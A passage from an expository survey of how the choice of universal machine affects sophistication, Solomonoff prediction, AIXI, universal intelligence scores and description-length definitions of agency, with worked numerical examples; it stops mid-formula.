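| All strings of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,070 |
| Those with exactly 700 1s | 40 | 876 | 916 | 966 |
| x alone | 916 | 0 | 916 | 916 |

For each number α, Kolmogorov's structure function gives the fewest bits needed to specify x's position in a set that can be described in at most α bits. For x on U, it is about 1,000 at α = 20 and 876 at α = 40. The structure ends where this sharp drop ends, at α = 40. After that, each extra bit of description lowers the function by one, because one bit is enough to say which half of a list contains x, and the function reaches 0 at α = 916.

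Sophistication reduces this curve to one number. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) defines it as the smallest K(S) among sets S that contain x and have a total K(S) + log₂|S| of at most K(x) + c, where c is a small allowance. With c = 10, the sophistication of x on U is 40 bits, since the set of strings with 700 1s has a total of 916. On W that set has a total of 966, which is 50 above K(x), so it no longer qualifies. The only sets that do are those that specify almost all of x, and the sophistication of x is roughly 900 bits. The string is therefore nearly all noise on U but nearly all structure on W, even though the two machines never differ by more than about 50 bits on the complexity of any object.

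Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two problems for sophistication*, argue that faults of this kind make many existing definitions unsound. In their talk *The problem of Sophistication*, they explain that for any constant, some universal machine puts every model except the string itself at a disadvantage of that size. So for any allowance c, the split fails on some machine. A large allowance also causes problems on ordinary machines. With c = 104, the set of all 1,000-bit strings qualifies even on U, and the sophistication of x falls from 40 to 20, although x is not a typical string of 1,000 bits.

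Their other problem concerns definitions that use machines as models instead of sets. A universal machine is then itself a model of fixed size that prints any string from that string's shortest program, so all the structure ends up in the part that is supposed to be noise. Most definitions therefore allow only machines that halt on every input. But Bloem and colleagues describe a universal machine that always halts because it stops after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit affects only programs with extremely long running times. For some choices of reference machine, this machine is the model that determines the sophistication of every normal string, so only structure that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack would count toward sophistication.

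One repair, coarse sophistication, adds the allowance c to the sophistication at each c and takes the smallest sum. For x this gives 40 on U and 140 on W (90 bits for the set plus an allowance of 50), and in general a bounded change in the machine now causes only a bounded change in the result. But *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) notes that slightly changing the weight given to the allowance can change the result drastically. Nobody can test these definitions on a string proven to be highly sophisticated, either. Such strings exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains that, by Chaitin's theorem, a formal system cannot prove that any particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain constant.

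*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) reported that sophistication can be defined independently of the computer. Bloem and colleagues think sophistication may be impossible to measure objectively, though they call their arguments informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. Their constructions show that the invariance theorem is not enough to make such a measure objective.

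In 1981 Kolmogorov asked how common it is for an object to have no simple set that captures its structure. An object x is (α, β)-stochastic if some finite set S containing x satisfies K(S) ≤ α and

K(x | S) > log₂|S| − β,

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program for x when the machine also receives S. The inequality means that x looks like a random member of S. The string with 700 1s is stochastic with α = 40 and a small β. *Algorithmic Statistics* calls the most extreme nonstochastic objects rare, and later work described the chance of producing a nonstochastic object by a random process as negligible.

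Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, shows that nonstochastic objects are common if we don't sort strings by length beforehand. When a universal machine runs a program supplied by coin tosses, the probability that it prints a nonstochastic object tends to zero as α grows, but more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero, including 1/log log α. For a rough explanation, consider k coin tosses where k has no short description. The natural model for the result is the set of all k-bit strings, but we can't describe this set without describing k. If we use probability distributions as models instead of sets, nonstochastic objects become exponentially rare, because a single simple distribution can cover many lengths without specifying k.

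In December 2026 Vovk added a contrasting result in *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects*. It lets the permitted complexity of the set grow with the complexity of the object, and very slow growth is enough. If we allow 2 log₂ K(x) bits for the set and a fixed β, the probability of printing an object that has complexity above *a* and no suitable set is at most a constant divided by *a* + 2. As *a* grows, this becomes a vanishing share of the total probability of printing an object with complexity above *a*.

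Both of Vovk's results hold for every universal machine, because a change of machine multiplies these probabilities by at most a constant factor. They also hold after a computable renaming of the objects, so Müller's objection does not affect them. But they concern only how common stochastic objects are. Whether a particular short string is stochastic for given α and β can still depend on the machine.

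### When enough data outweigh the constant

The usual defence of simplicity priors is that in prediction enough data outweigh the constant. Solomonoff's predictor uses a weighted mixture of hypotheses,

ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + …,

where μ_i(x) is the probability that the i-th hypothesis gives to the data x, and w_i is about 2^-K for a hypothesis of complexity K. We can measure the loss on each prediction by −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/4 costs two. The losses over a whole sequence add up to −log₂ of the probability of the sequence. Since ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of its terms, it follows that

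loss of ξ − loss of μ_i ≤ −log₂ w_i.

Sterkenburg (2026) gives this proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. Hay (2007) summarizes the result in *Universal Semimeasures* by saying that universal predictors outperform all others, except for a penalty no greater than the other predictor's complexity. If a hypothesis has a complexity of 40 bits, Solomonoff's predictor falls behind it by at most about 40 bits, however long the data.

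Solomonoff's error bound of 1978 concerns the predicted probabilities themselves. Suppose a computable distribution μ generates the data. Let ξ_t and μ_t be the probabilities that the mixture and the true distribution give to a 1 at step t. The expected extra loss is then at most K(μ) bits, up to a constant. A standard inequality says that a gap between two such probabilities costs at least 2/ln 2 times its square in expected bits. Therefore the expected value of

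(ξ_1 − μ_1)² + (ξ_2 − μ_2)² + (ξ_3 − μ_3)² + …

is at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ). If K(μ) is 40 bits, we should expect at most about 1,400 predictions in the entire infinite sequence to be wrong by 0.1 or more. At 60 bits the limit is about 2,100. Adding 10,000 bits for a badly chosen machine raises it by about 350,000, which is still finite.

V is not a bad choice in terms of total loss. Let x and y now be infinite sequences. V's predictor gives weight 1/2 to y and weight 1/2 to U's mixture, so its total loss is at most one bit more than that of U's predictor, even though V reverses which of x and y is simpler. U's predictor can lose about 59 bits more than V's, but only if the data follow y for a long time. The choice of machine therefore affects total loss much less than it affects which hypothesis is simpler.

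These bounds leave open when the errors occur. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland defend Solomonoff's method in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), but they acknowledge that a suitable machine can produce an arbitrary distribution on sequences of any fixed length. The bounds therefore guarantee nothing about the first million predictions until we choose a machine. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although such sequences have probability zero if the data come from a computable distribution.

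Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Solomonoff's predictors are not computable, so in practice one must use a computable approximation. But two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions, even on data from a computable distribution. Defenders can therefore answer the complaint about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, or the complaint about computability by appealing to approximations, but not both. The dilemma seems sound, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, for the same reason that a computable martingale does.

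Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the method's success. The proof of the loss bound uses only the assumption that every hypothesis has some positive weight. Every computable choice of positive weights for the hypotheses in Solomonoff's mixture corresponds to some universal machine, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), he had concluded that the supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that algorithms can describe the patterns in the data. An argument that one machine is the natural one therefore looks to him like an argument for a particular bias, which we would have to defend on its own merits.

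Ebtekar and colleagues accept that some bias is unavoidable. In their example, an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes the value 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fit these values, but the first predicts 0 at 0 and the second predicts 9. They prefer the first because it was accessible before the data arrived, whereas nobody could have singled out the second without already knowing the three data points. They do not claim that the first is simpler in any absolute sense.

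They formalize accessibility by giving the reference machine an extra tape containing all the information the predictor already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Specifying *Hamlet* then takes few bits if the play is on the tape, because a short pointer can locate it. They prove that a rival can outperform the resulting predictor by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's program but not on the tape. The tape also includes a description of any more suitable machine available to the predictor, so they see no need to worry about having started with the wrong one.

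This replaces much of an arbitrary choice with a factual question about what information the predictor already has. But the constant still depends on the reference machine, which has to find the better machine on the tape, and a machine like V can still print y when its program is 0, whatever the tape contains. They answer that one can choose a reference machine that makes all the constants in their theorems small. That is reasonable advice for designing a predictor, but it doesn't give two people who start from different machines a reason to agree after a few observations.

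The two sides also disagree about neural networks. Chris Mingard and colleagues found in 2025 that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression method, can describe briefly. Ebtekar and colleagues count this among the signs that modern models have a general bias towards short programs. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting as a fact about one bias and one compression method, but sees little use in saying that this bias approximates "the" universal prior when there are infinitely many such priors.

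All the bounds in this defence assume that the predictor's choices don't affect which data arrive. An agent that acts on its predictions may never see the observations that would correct a bad choice of machine.

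## Measuring intelligence with a simplicity prior, 2000–2026

In 2000, Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent, now known as AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the next action after every history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment gives the probability of each observation and reward after every history and action.

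AIXI's environment is unknown, so it uses a mixture ξ that includes every computable environment and, like Solomonoff's, weights each by about 2^-K. It takes the action with the highest total expected reward under ξ, assuming it acts as well as possible from then on. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as elimination, since a program drops out of the mixture once its output conflicts with the history.

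No algorithm can compute AIXI's choices, as Hutter acknowledged. He called the theory "parameterless" and argued that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) more cautiously describes the theory as nearly parameter-free. One still has to choose a universal machine and decide how much to discount later rewards.

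### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. To define K(μ), they list the environments and take the length of the shortest program that prints μ's place on the list. Goals have no symbol of their own, because each environment determines what it rewards. The weights 2^-K(μ) make the sum finite and favour agents that do well in simple environments. With the same machine and weights, AIXI has the highest possible score.

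An environment's weight depends on how complex it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent can also score highly without succeeding in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if the player answers "yes". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player says "yes" every time, but in this game the player is shot for the thirteenth "yes". A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive.

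A toy case with three environments illustrates the formula. In every round the agent chooses up or down, and the available reward is 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on. The environment Up gives the reward for choosing up, and Down gives it for choosing down. Alternate, adapted from one of Legg and Hutter's examples, gives it in the first round and then whenever the action differs from the previous one. On machine A, the shortest programs for Up, Alternate and Down are 1, 3 and 4 bits long, so the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. Machine B swaps the programs for Up and Alternate.

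The three agents to compare are one that always chooses up, one that alternates starting with up, and a learner. The learner starts with up. If it gets no reward, it must be in Down, so it chooses down from then on. If it gets a reward, it tries up again and can infer from the result whether it is in Up or Alternate.

| Agent | Reward in Up | Reward in Alternate | Reward in Down | Score on A | Score on B |
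|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| Alternator | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.479 | 0.604 |
| Learner | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.531 |

The learner's score on A is 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 3/4 + 1/16 × 1/2 = 0.625. No policy scores higher on A, so the learner is AIXI for machine A in this small world. On machine B, the learner scores lower than the alternator, which does not learn.

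Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also defended their uncomputable definition by comparing it with Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, since no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random. The comparison is fair with respect to computability, but Martin-Löf's definition picks out the same sequences on every machine, whereas the ranking of agents by universal intelligence can depend on the machine.

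### A prior that forbids deviation

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how much damage the choice of machine can do. It measures a policy's value as a weighted average of its expected rewards, with later rewards counting for less, so every value lies between 0 and 1.

Take any computable policy π and any mixture ξ of the kind AIXI uses. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν pays 0, and it pays 0 forever after. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell. For a small number ε, they define a new mixture

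ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Every environment still has a positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ. The weights add up to less than 1, but only their ratios matter. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior.

Suppose the agent has two levers, and in the true environment the left one gives a reward of 0.2 every time and the right one gives 1. Let π be "always pull the left lever" and let ε be 0.1, so ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.05. While the agent pulls the left lever, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so the evidence never changes the ratio of their weights, which is still ten to one after a million pulls.

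AIXI assigns probability 10/11 to ν, in which pulling the right lever means no reward from then on. The expected value of pulling it is therefore at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if ξ predicts the maximum reward. Once ξ predicts the left lever's reward accurately, the agent expects 0.2 from staying with that lever, so it stays and receives a fifth of the reward it could get. A single pull of the right lever would give a reward of 1 where ν predicts 0, which would permanently rule out ν.

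In general, AIXI with this prior follows π as long as π's expected future value under ξ exceeds ε. Below that threshold, the agent has little expected value to lose and may deviate from π. But ε can be arbitrarily small, and discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, so Leike and Hutter can bring AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that of π in every environment at once.

They also describe an indifference prior, for an agent that counts only the rewards from its first m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of each program to decide, at each step, whether to swap the agent's two actions before the environment receives them. At each step, as many programs swap the actions as leave them alone, so both actions always have the same expected reward, and AIXI's choice depends only on how it breaks ties. The machine is contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Leike's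 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited resources, from taking any action.

### Why data do not rescue the agent

The dogmatic prior predicts very well. As long as the agent pulls the left lever, ξ′ gives every history 0.55 times the probability that ξ gives it, so its total loss is only 0.86 bits more than that of ξ, however long the sequence. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a stronger guarantee. If the true distribution has positive weight in a mixture, the mixture's predictions about the entire future converge to the correct ones with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) relies on this theorem.

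By a similar theorem, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. In the example, it correctly expects 0.2 from the left lever. But the theorem does not cover actions that AIXI never takes. Solomonoff's error bound limits the number of wrong predictions, and a false belief about a lever AIXI never pulls doesn't cause any.

Changing the machine changes a universal prior by at most a constant factor. A factor of ten adds at most about 3.3 bits to a predictor's total log loss. An agent, however, takes the action with the larger expected reward. The same factor can change which action that is, and the action then determines which data the agent will see.

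AIXI could learn from the results of another policy's actions. If another policy controlled the levers first and pulled the right one just once, that would refute ν before AIXI took over. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a general theorem to this effect that Hutter proved in 2002: if any policy can become optimal in the long run from the data that some earlier policy generates, then AIXI does too.

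Wyeth and Hutter found a separate difficulty for agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Suppose every second bit of a sequence copies the bit before it. If an adversary chooses the other bits, the probability that Solomonoff's mixture assigns to the copies can fail to approach 1. The usual guarantee holds only if the whole sequence comes from a distribution in the mixture, and AIXI's actions don't come from one. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would produce such a sequence.

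### Scores at either extreme

The universal intelligence of a policy is its value under the mixture ξ, so a bad prior also distorts the score. Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, we can choose a machine that makes its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

It is even easier to give AIXI a low score. Let *a* be the first action that AIXI takes on the original machine. Define an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with *a* and reward 1 forever otherwise, and give this environment weight 0.99 in a new measure. The original AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The same construction works against any policy with a definite first action. Even under the original measure, an AIXI that is dogmatic about a very bad policy scores close to the minimum.

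AIXI also has an optimality property whose definition does not involve the machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

The proof compares any policy π with a rival that earns more reward in some environment. The two must choose different actions after some shared history. A second environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 at every step if the agent takes π's action and 0 at every step if it doesn't. This environment is computable even if π is not, since it only has to store one finite history and one action. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, and this property does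 not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that every known optimality result for AIXI was either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine.

### Looking for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose a machine with threats of hell built in. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural, but they could not turn this into a workable criterion. An obvious criterion is that the machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other using a short prefix. The machine for the dogmatic prior does well on this. They estimate that it needs at most four extra bits to imitate the original machine when ε is 0.1. For the original machine to imitate it, the prefix has to describe the original machine, π and ε, but this description can be short if π is a simple policy such as "always pull the left lever". The criterion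 also requires someone to choose the standard machine.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, now grant that the choice of machine "may have impact beyond a theoretical nuisance". They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it. In the lever example, this would help if the data included someone pulling the right lever. But a prior can also give high probability to a threat that applies only to this agent and begins when it starts acting for itself, and records of what happened to others would not refute that.

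### Forcing the agent to explore

Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to increase its future reward, and with a bad prior it may never expect this. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does. BayesExp's shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over time, tends to zero whichever machine defines the prior.

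In Thompson sampling, the agent explores by picking an environment at random according to its current weights, acting for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picking again. In the lever example, about one pick in eleven comes from ξ instead of ν, and the agent eventually picks an environment in which the right lever is better. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected value of this policy converges to the optimum.

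Kim and Lee obtained a stronger guarantee in February 2026 for an agent called AIQI, which predicts its own future reward for each action without modelling the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it acts at random. With probability one, its shortfall eventually stays within about ε of zero if its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own future rewards. The theorem requires τ to be at most ε(1 − γ)/10, where γ is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, one random action in a thousand is enough. No deterministic policy, including AIXI, can give this guarantee for any ε below 1/4.

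Kim and Lee's method also works for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own behaviour. In 2023, Catt and colleagues tried to prove that Self-AIXI becomes optimal, but their proof needed assumptions that Wyeth later criticized as unjustified. Adding random actions makes those assumptions unnecessary.

These guarantees handle the choice of machine much as the definitions of randomness do, by ignoring any finite initial stretch. This is harmless for a sequence, but an agent can permanently damage itself in a finite time. Suppose one of two buttons destroys the agent. If one action in a thousand is random, the agent will press that button by chance after about 2,000 steps on average. The guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent only with what is achievable from its present situation. Once the agent is destroyed, every policy receives no reward, so the agent's shortfall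 is zero.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves more generally that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever. Every conceivable event then either happens or becomes impossible to bring about, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitated. Bounding the reward that Thompson sampling loses along the way also requires assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

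Forced exploration helps the agent with two levers but can kill the agent with two buttons. Before trying the second option, the two agents may have exactly the same data. Whether an agent should try it depends on how probable the agent considers disaster, and that probability comes from its prior.

### Restricting the environments

The prior matters much less when the agent cannot get trapped in a permanent hell. An ergodic Markov decision process guarantees this: the agent sees the current state, the next state depends only on this state and the action, and the agent can always get back to any state. Leike and Hutter note that in this class an agent that maximizes expected reward does become optimal, provided that it looks further ahead over time.

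AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because the possible loss of later rewards does not deter it. If it also counts later rewards, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing. The restriction to a class of environments has to apply to the agent's prior as well as to the test, because AIXI can get stuck even in an ordinary game with two levers if its prior allows for environments outside the class.

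A restricted class of environments therefore gives meaningful results, but for a narrower notion of intelligence than the one Legg and Hutter wanted to define. Genewein and colleagues also note that any restriction adds strong assumptions, at least implicitly. Practical tests still need a restriction because they can try only finitely many environments. Legg and Veness tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and found it difficult. Any such test also has to fix a reference machine, so its results would show how agents compare relative to that machine.

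### Accepting a relative measure

Leike and Hutter accepted that AIXI depends on the choice of machine and called it a relative theory of intelligence, but allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence, which is correct if the agent and the measure use the same machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by success in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. Without that appeal, 2^-K is one of many possible weightings.

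Most recent work on AIXI tries to extend it rather than find the right machine. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets the agent pursue goals other than reward, and notes that objective guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in so many environments. Wyeth and Hutter study agents that are part of the world they predict, as do Meulemans and colleagues. None of this work provides an invariance theorem for AIXI, and Leike and Hutter's results rule one out unless the machine meets a further condition.

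A relative measure can rank agents once we name a machine, but changing the machine can almost always reverse the ranking of two agents, as the proof about Pareto optimality shows. If two policies choose differently after the same history, while later rewards still count, there is an environment that rewards the first policy's choice forever and another that rewards the second's. Each policy ranks higher under a machine that gives enough weight to the environment rewarding its choice.

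## Defining agents and optimizers by short descriptions, 1970–2026

Universal intelligence assigns a score to every policy, including a rock's, but doesn't separate things that pursue goals from things that don't. Several definitions try to do this by comparing the lengths of descriptions. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if stating its goal, such as "it wants to win at chess", gives a shorter account of its behaviour than listing its reactions. The invariance theorem fixes such lengths only up to a constant, so for each definition we need to know whether its classifications are O(1)-robust.

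### The whole against its parts

The earliest proposal of this kind concerned life. Chaitin suggested in 1970 that we could recognize an organism by comparing the complexity of the whole with that of its parts, and he developed the idea in *Toward a Mathematical Definition of "Life"* (1979). He worked with geometric patterns in a simplified universe. For a pattern X and a width d, K_d(X) is the smallest number of bits that describes X piece by piece, when no piece is wider than d:

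K_d(X) = min [K(α) + K(X_1) + … + K(X_k)].

Here X_1, …, X_k are the pieces and α specifies how they fit together. The programs for different pieces cannot share information, so if the pieces have a lot in common, K_d(X) is much larger than K(X). The difference K_d(X) − K(X) measures how organized X is at that scale.

Suppose X consists of 1,000 random cells and an exact copy of them. Describing the whole takes about 1,000 bits, but describing the two halves separately takes about 2,000, so the gap is about 1,000 bits. If X is instead 2,000 random cells with no copying, there is no gap. The measure therefore distinguishes organization from randomness, although both can make K(X) large.

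A crystal made of 100 identical pieces also has a gap. If each piece has a 20-bit description, the pieces take 2,000 bits separately and the whole takes perhaps 50, so the gap is 1,950 bits, nearly twice that of the copied pattern. On a universal machine where the description of one crystal piece is 15 bits shorter, the pieces take only 500 bits and the crystal's gap falls to about 450. The gap for the copied pattern hardly changes, so it is now the larger of the two. The invariance theorem allows the description length of each piece to change by up to a constant, and these changes add up over the pieces, so using a larger crystal doesn't remove the dependence on the machine.

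*Order, organization, and randomness* (Cosgrove, 2024) describes Chaitin's proposal as defining life by the relation between organization and compressibility. Shared information seems too weak to define life, whichever machine is used. The two halves of the copied pattern share 1,000 bits, but neither does anything for the other, whereas an animal's heart and lungs keep each other working. Chaitin later modeled an organism instead as a computer program that undergoes random mutations. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) proves for two such models that the program's fitness increases, and at what rate.

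### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described agency in terms of how an observer predicts a system. The observer can predict it from its physical construction, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance. In Dennett's view, we are justified in treating something as an agent when that is a useful way to predict it.

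*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical descriptions of systems with descriptions of their goals. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than "it wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A mechanical description of the go program AlphaGo would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

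Dennett gave no formula, and usefulness depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a number. We need a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure μ on the set of possible outcomes, which describes what would happen without any optimization. If the outcome is x, the optimization power in bits is

−log₂ [μ(outcomes at least as good as x) / μ(all outcomes)].

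For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and the system achieves the fourth best, the power is log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. If μ instead gives the four best outcomes a total probability of 1/2, the power is 1 bit. The formula doesn't involve a universal machine, so the result depends only on the outcome achieved and the choice of μ and preferences.

Any outcome looks optimized if we assume the right preferences. Thirty coin tosses could be the work of a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky's answer is to count the bits needed to describe the mind. Describing what it wants and how powerful it is should shorten our description of what happens by more bits than it adds. A preference for one arbitrary string of thirty tosses takes about thirty bits to describe, so it saves nothing. The description must also be better than any that doesn't mention optimization. We needn't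 say that a coin wants to come up heads if we can say that it always does. Because this test compares program lengths, it again depends on the choice of machine. Yudkowsky also calls the test epistemic, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being by modeling them as a set of moving parts.

A reader of the post pointed out that an outcome can score well on optimization power without being evidence for an optimizer. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would exert at least 100 bits of power. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, because the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the outcome is with an optimizer as well as by chance.

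### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues supply both probabilities. They observe a system's inputs x and outputs y, and they compare two mixtures of hypotheses. The device mixture M_d consists of programs that map inputs directly to outputs. The agent mixture M_g consists of utility functions, each of which predicts that the system will usually choose the best action for that utility function and will sometimes make a mistake. If ℓ is the length of a description on the reference machine, the mixtures are

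M_d(y|x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(d) d(y|x) and M_g(y|x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(u) π_u(y|x),

where the sums run over devices d and utility functions u, and π_u is the nearly optimal policy for u. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The experiments used much smaller mixtures that could be computed. A triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal was to reach one of the four balloons. A device chose its next move based on its last move and what was in front of it, which gave 24 possible contexts. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because hardly any simple device would get there.

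In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The original agent mixture explained this worse than the device mixture did. When the experimenters allowed agents to change goals, the test clearly classified the triangle as an agent. The result therefore depended on what they allowed an agent to do, even though the test didn't use a universal machine.

With universal mixtures, the choice of machine matters even more. One of the programs in the device mixture is an interpreter, which takes a utility function and works out the best actions. Any agent is therefore also a device, with a description at most c bits longer, where c is the length of the interpreter. So M_d is at least 2^-c M_g, and P(agent) is at most 2^c/(2^c + 1). On a machine with a 3-bit interpreter, for example, no system can have more than an 8/9 probability of being an agent.

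Similarly, any deterministic device can be described as an agent whose utility function gives reward only as long as its outputs match the device's. Describing this utility function takes only a fixed number of bits more than the device's program. The shortest descriptions of a deterministic system as an agent and as a device therefore have the same length up to a constant. Whether the system counts as an agent depends entirely on differences that the invariance theorem leaves open, so the classification is not O(1)-robust.

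Orseau and colleagues note the interpreter's role. They suggest using the speed prior, which also penalizes running time and so gives less weight to a program that imitates an agent by planning everything from scratch. But their formalism doesn't count the time an agent spends planning, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving utility functions weight 2^-2ℓ(u) instead of 2^-ℓ(u), and the doubled exponent is a further choice. They also accept in principle that the definition is relative. Their subtitle is "A Relative Definition of Agency", and they describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

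### Utility as a code

Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects goals with short descriptions in another way. In information theory, the best code for a probability distribution P gives outcome x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so likely outcomes get short codewords. Wentworth turns a utility function u into a distribution by setting

P(x) = 2^(a·u(x) + b),

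where a is any positive number and b makes the probabilities add up to 1. The codeword for x then has −a·u(x) − b bits, so raising expected utility is the same as shortening the expected codeword.

If a finished house has utility 1, a pile of lumber has utility 0, and a = 3, then the house gets probability 8/9 and a codeword of 0.17 bits, and the lumber gets probability 1/9 and a codeword of 3.17 bits. Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over many outcomes encoded together. If a builder raises the actual probability of a house from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected length falls from 2.57 bits to 0.47. This saving of 2.1 bits is exactly 3 times the gain in expected utility, which is 0.7.

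If Q is the actual distribution of outcomes, the expected length is also equal to

H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where the entropy H(Q) measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and the divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. When the entropy is fixed, maximizing utility therefore means making the world resemble the distribution P as closely as possible.

This is a theorem, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, and it doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine because it doesn't involve one. "Description length" here means length in a code built from the utility function, not the length of the shortest program. If a builder prefers rubble, then rubble has a short description in that builder's code. For the same reason, we cannot use the theorem to determine whether something is an agent. We need a utility function before we can construct the code, and we still have to choose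 the number a and the list of possible outcomes.

### Doing better than a random simple policy

Vanessa Kosoy's measure applies the idea of optimization power to policies. Choose a baseline distribution ξ over policies and let U(π) be the expected utility of policy π. If G is the policy that the system actually follows, then

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π) ≥ U(G)],

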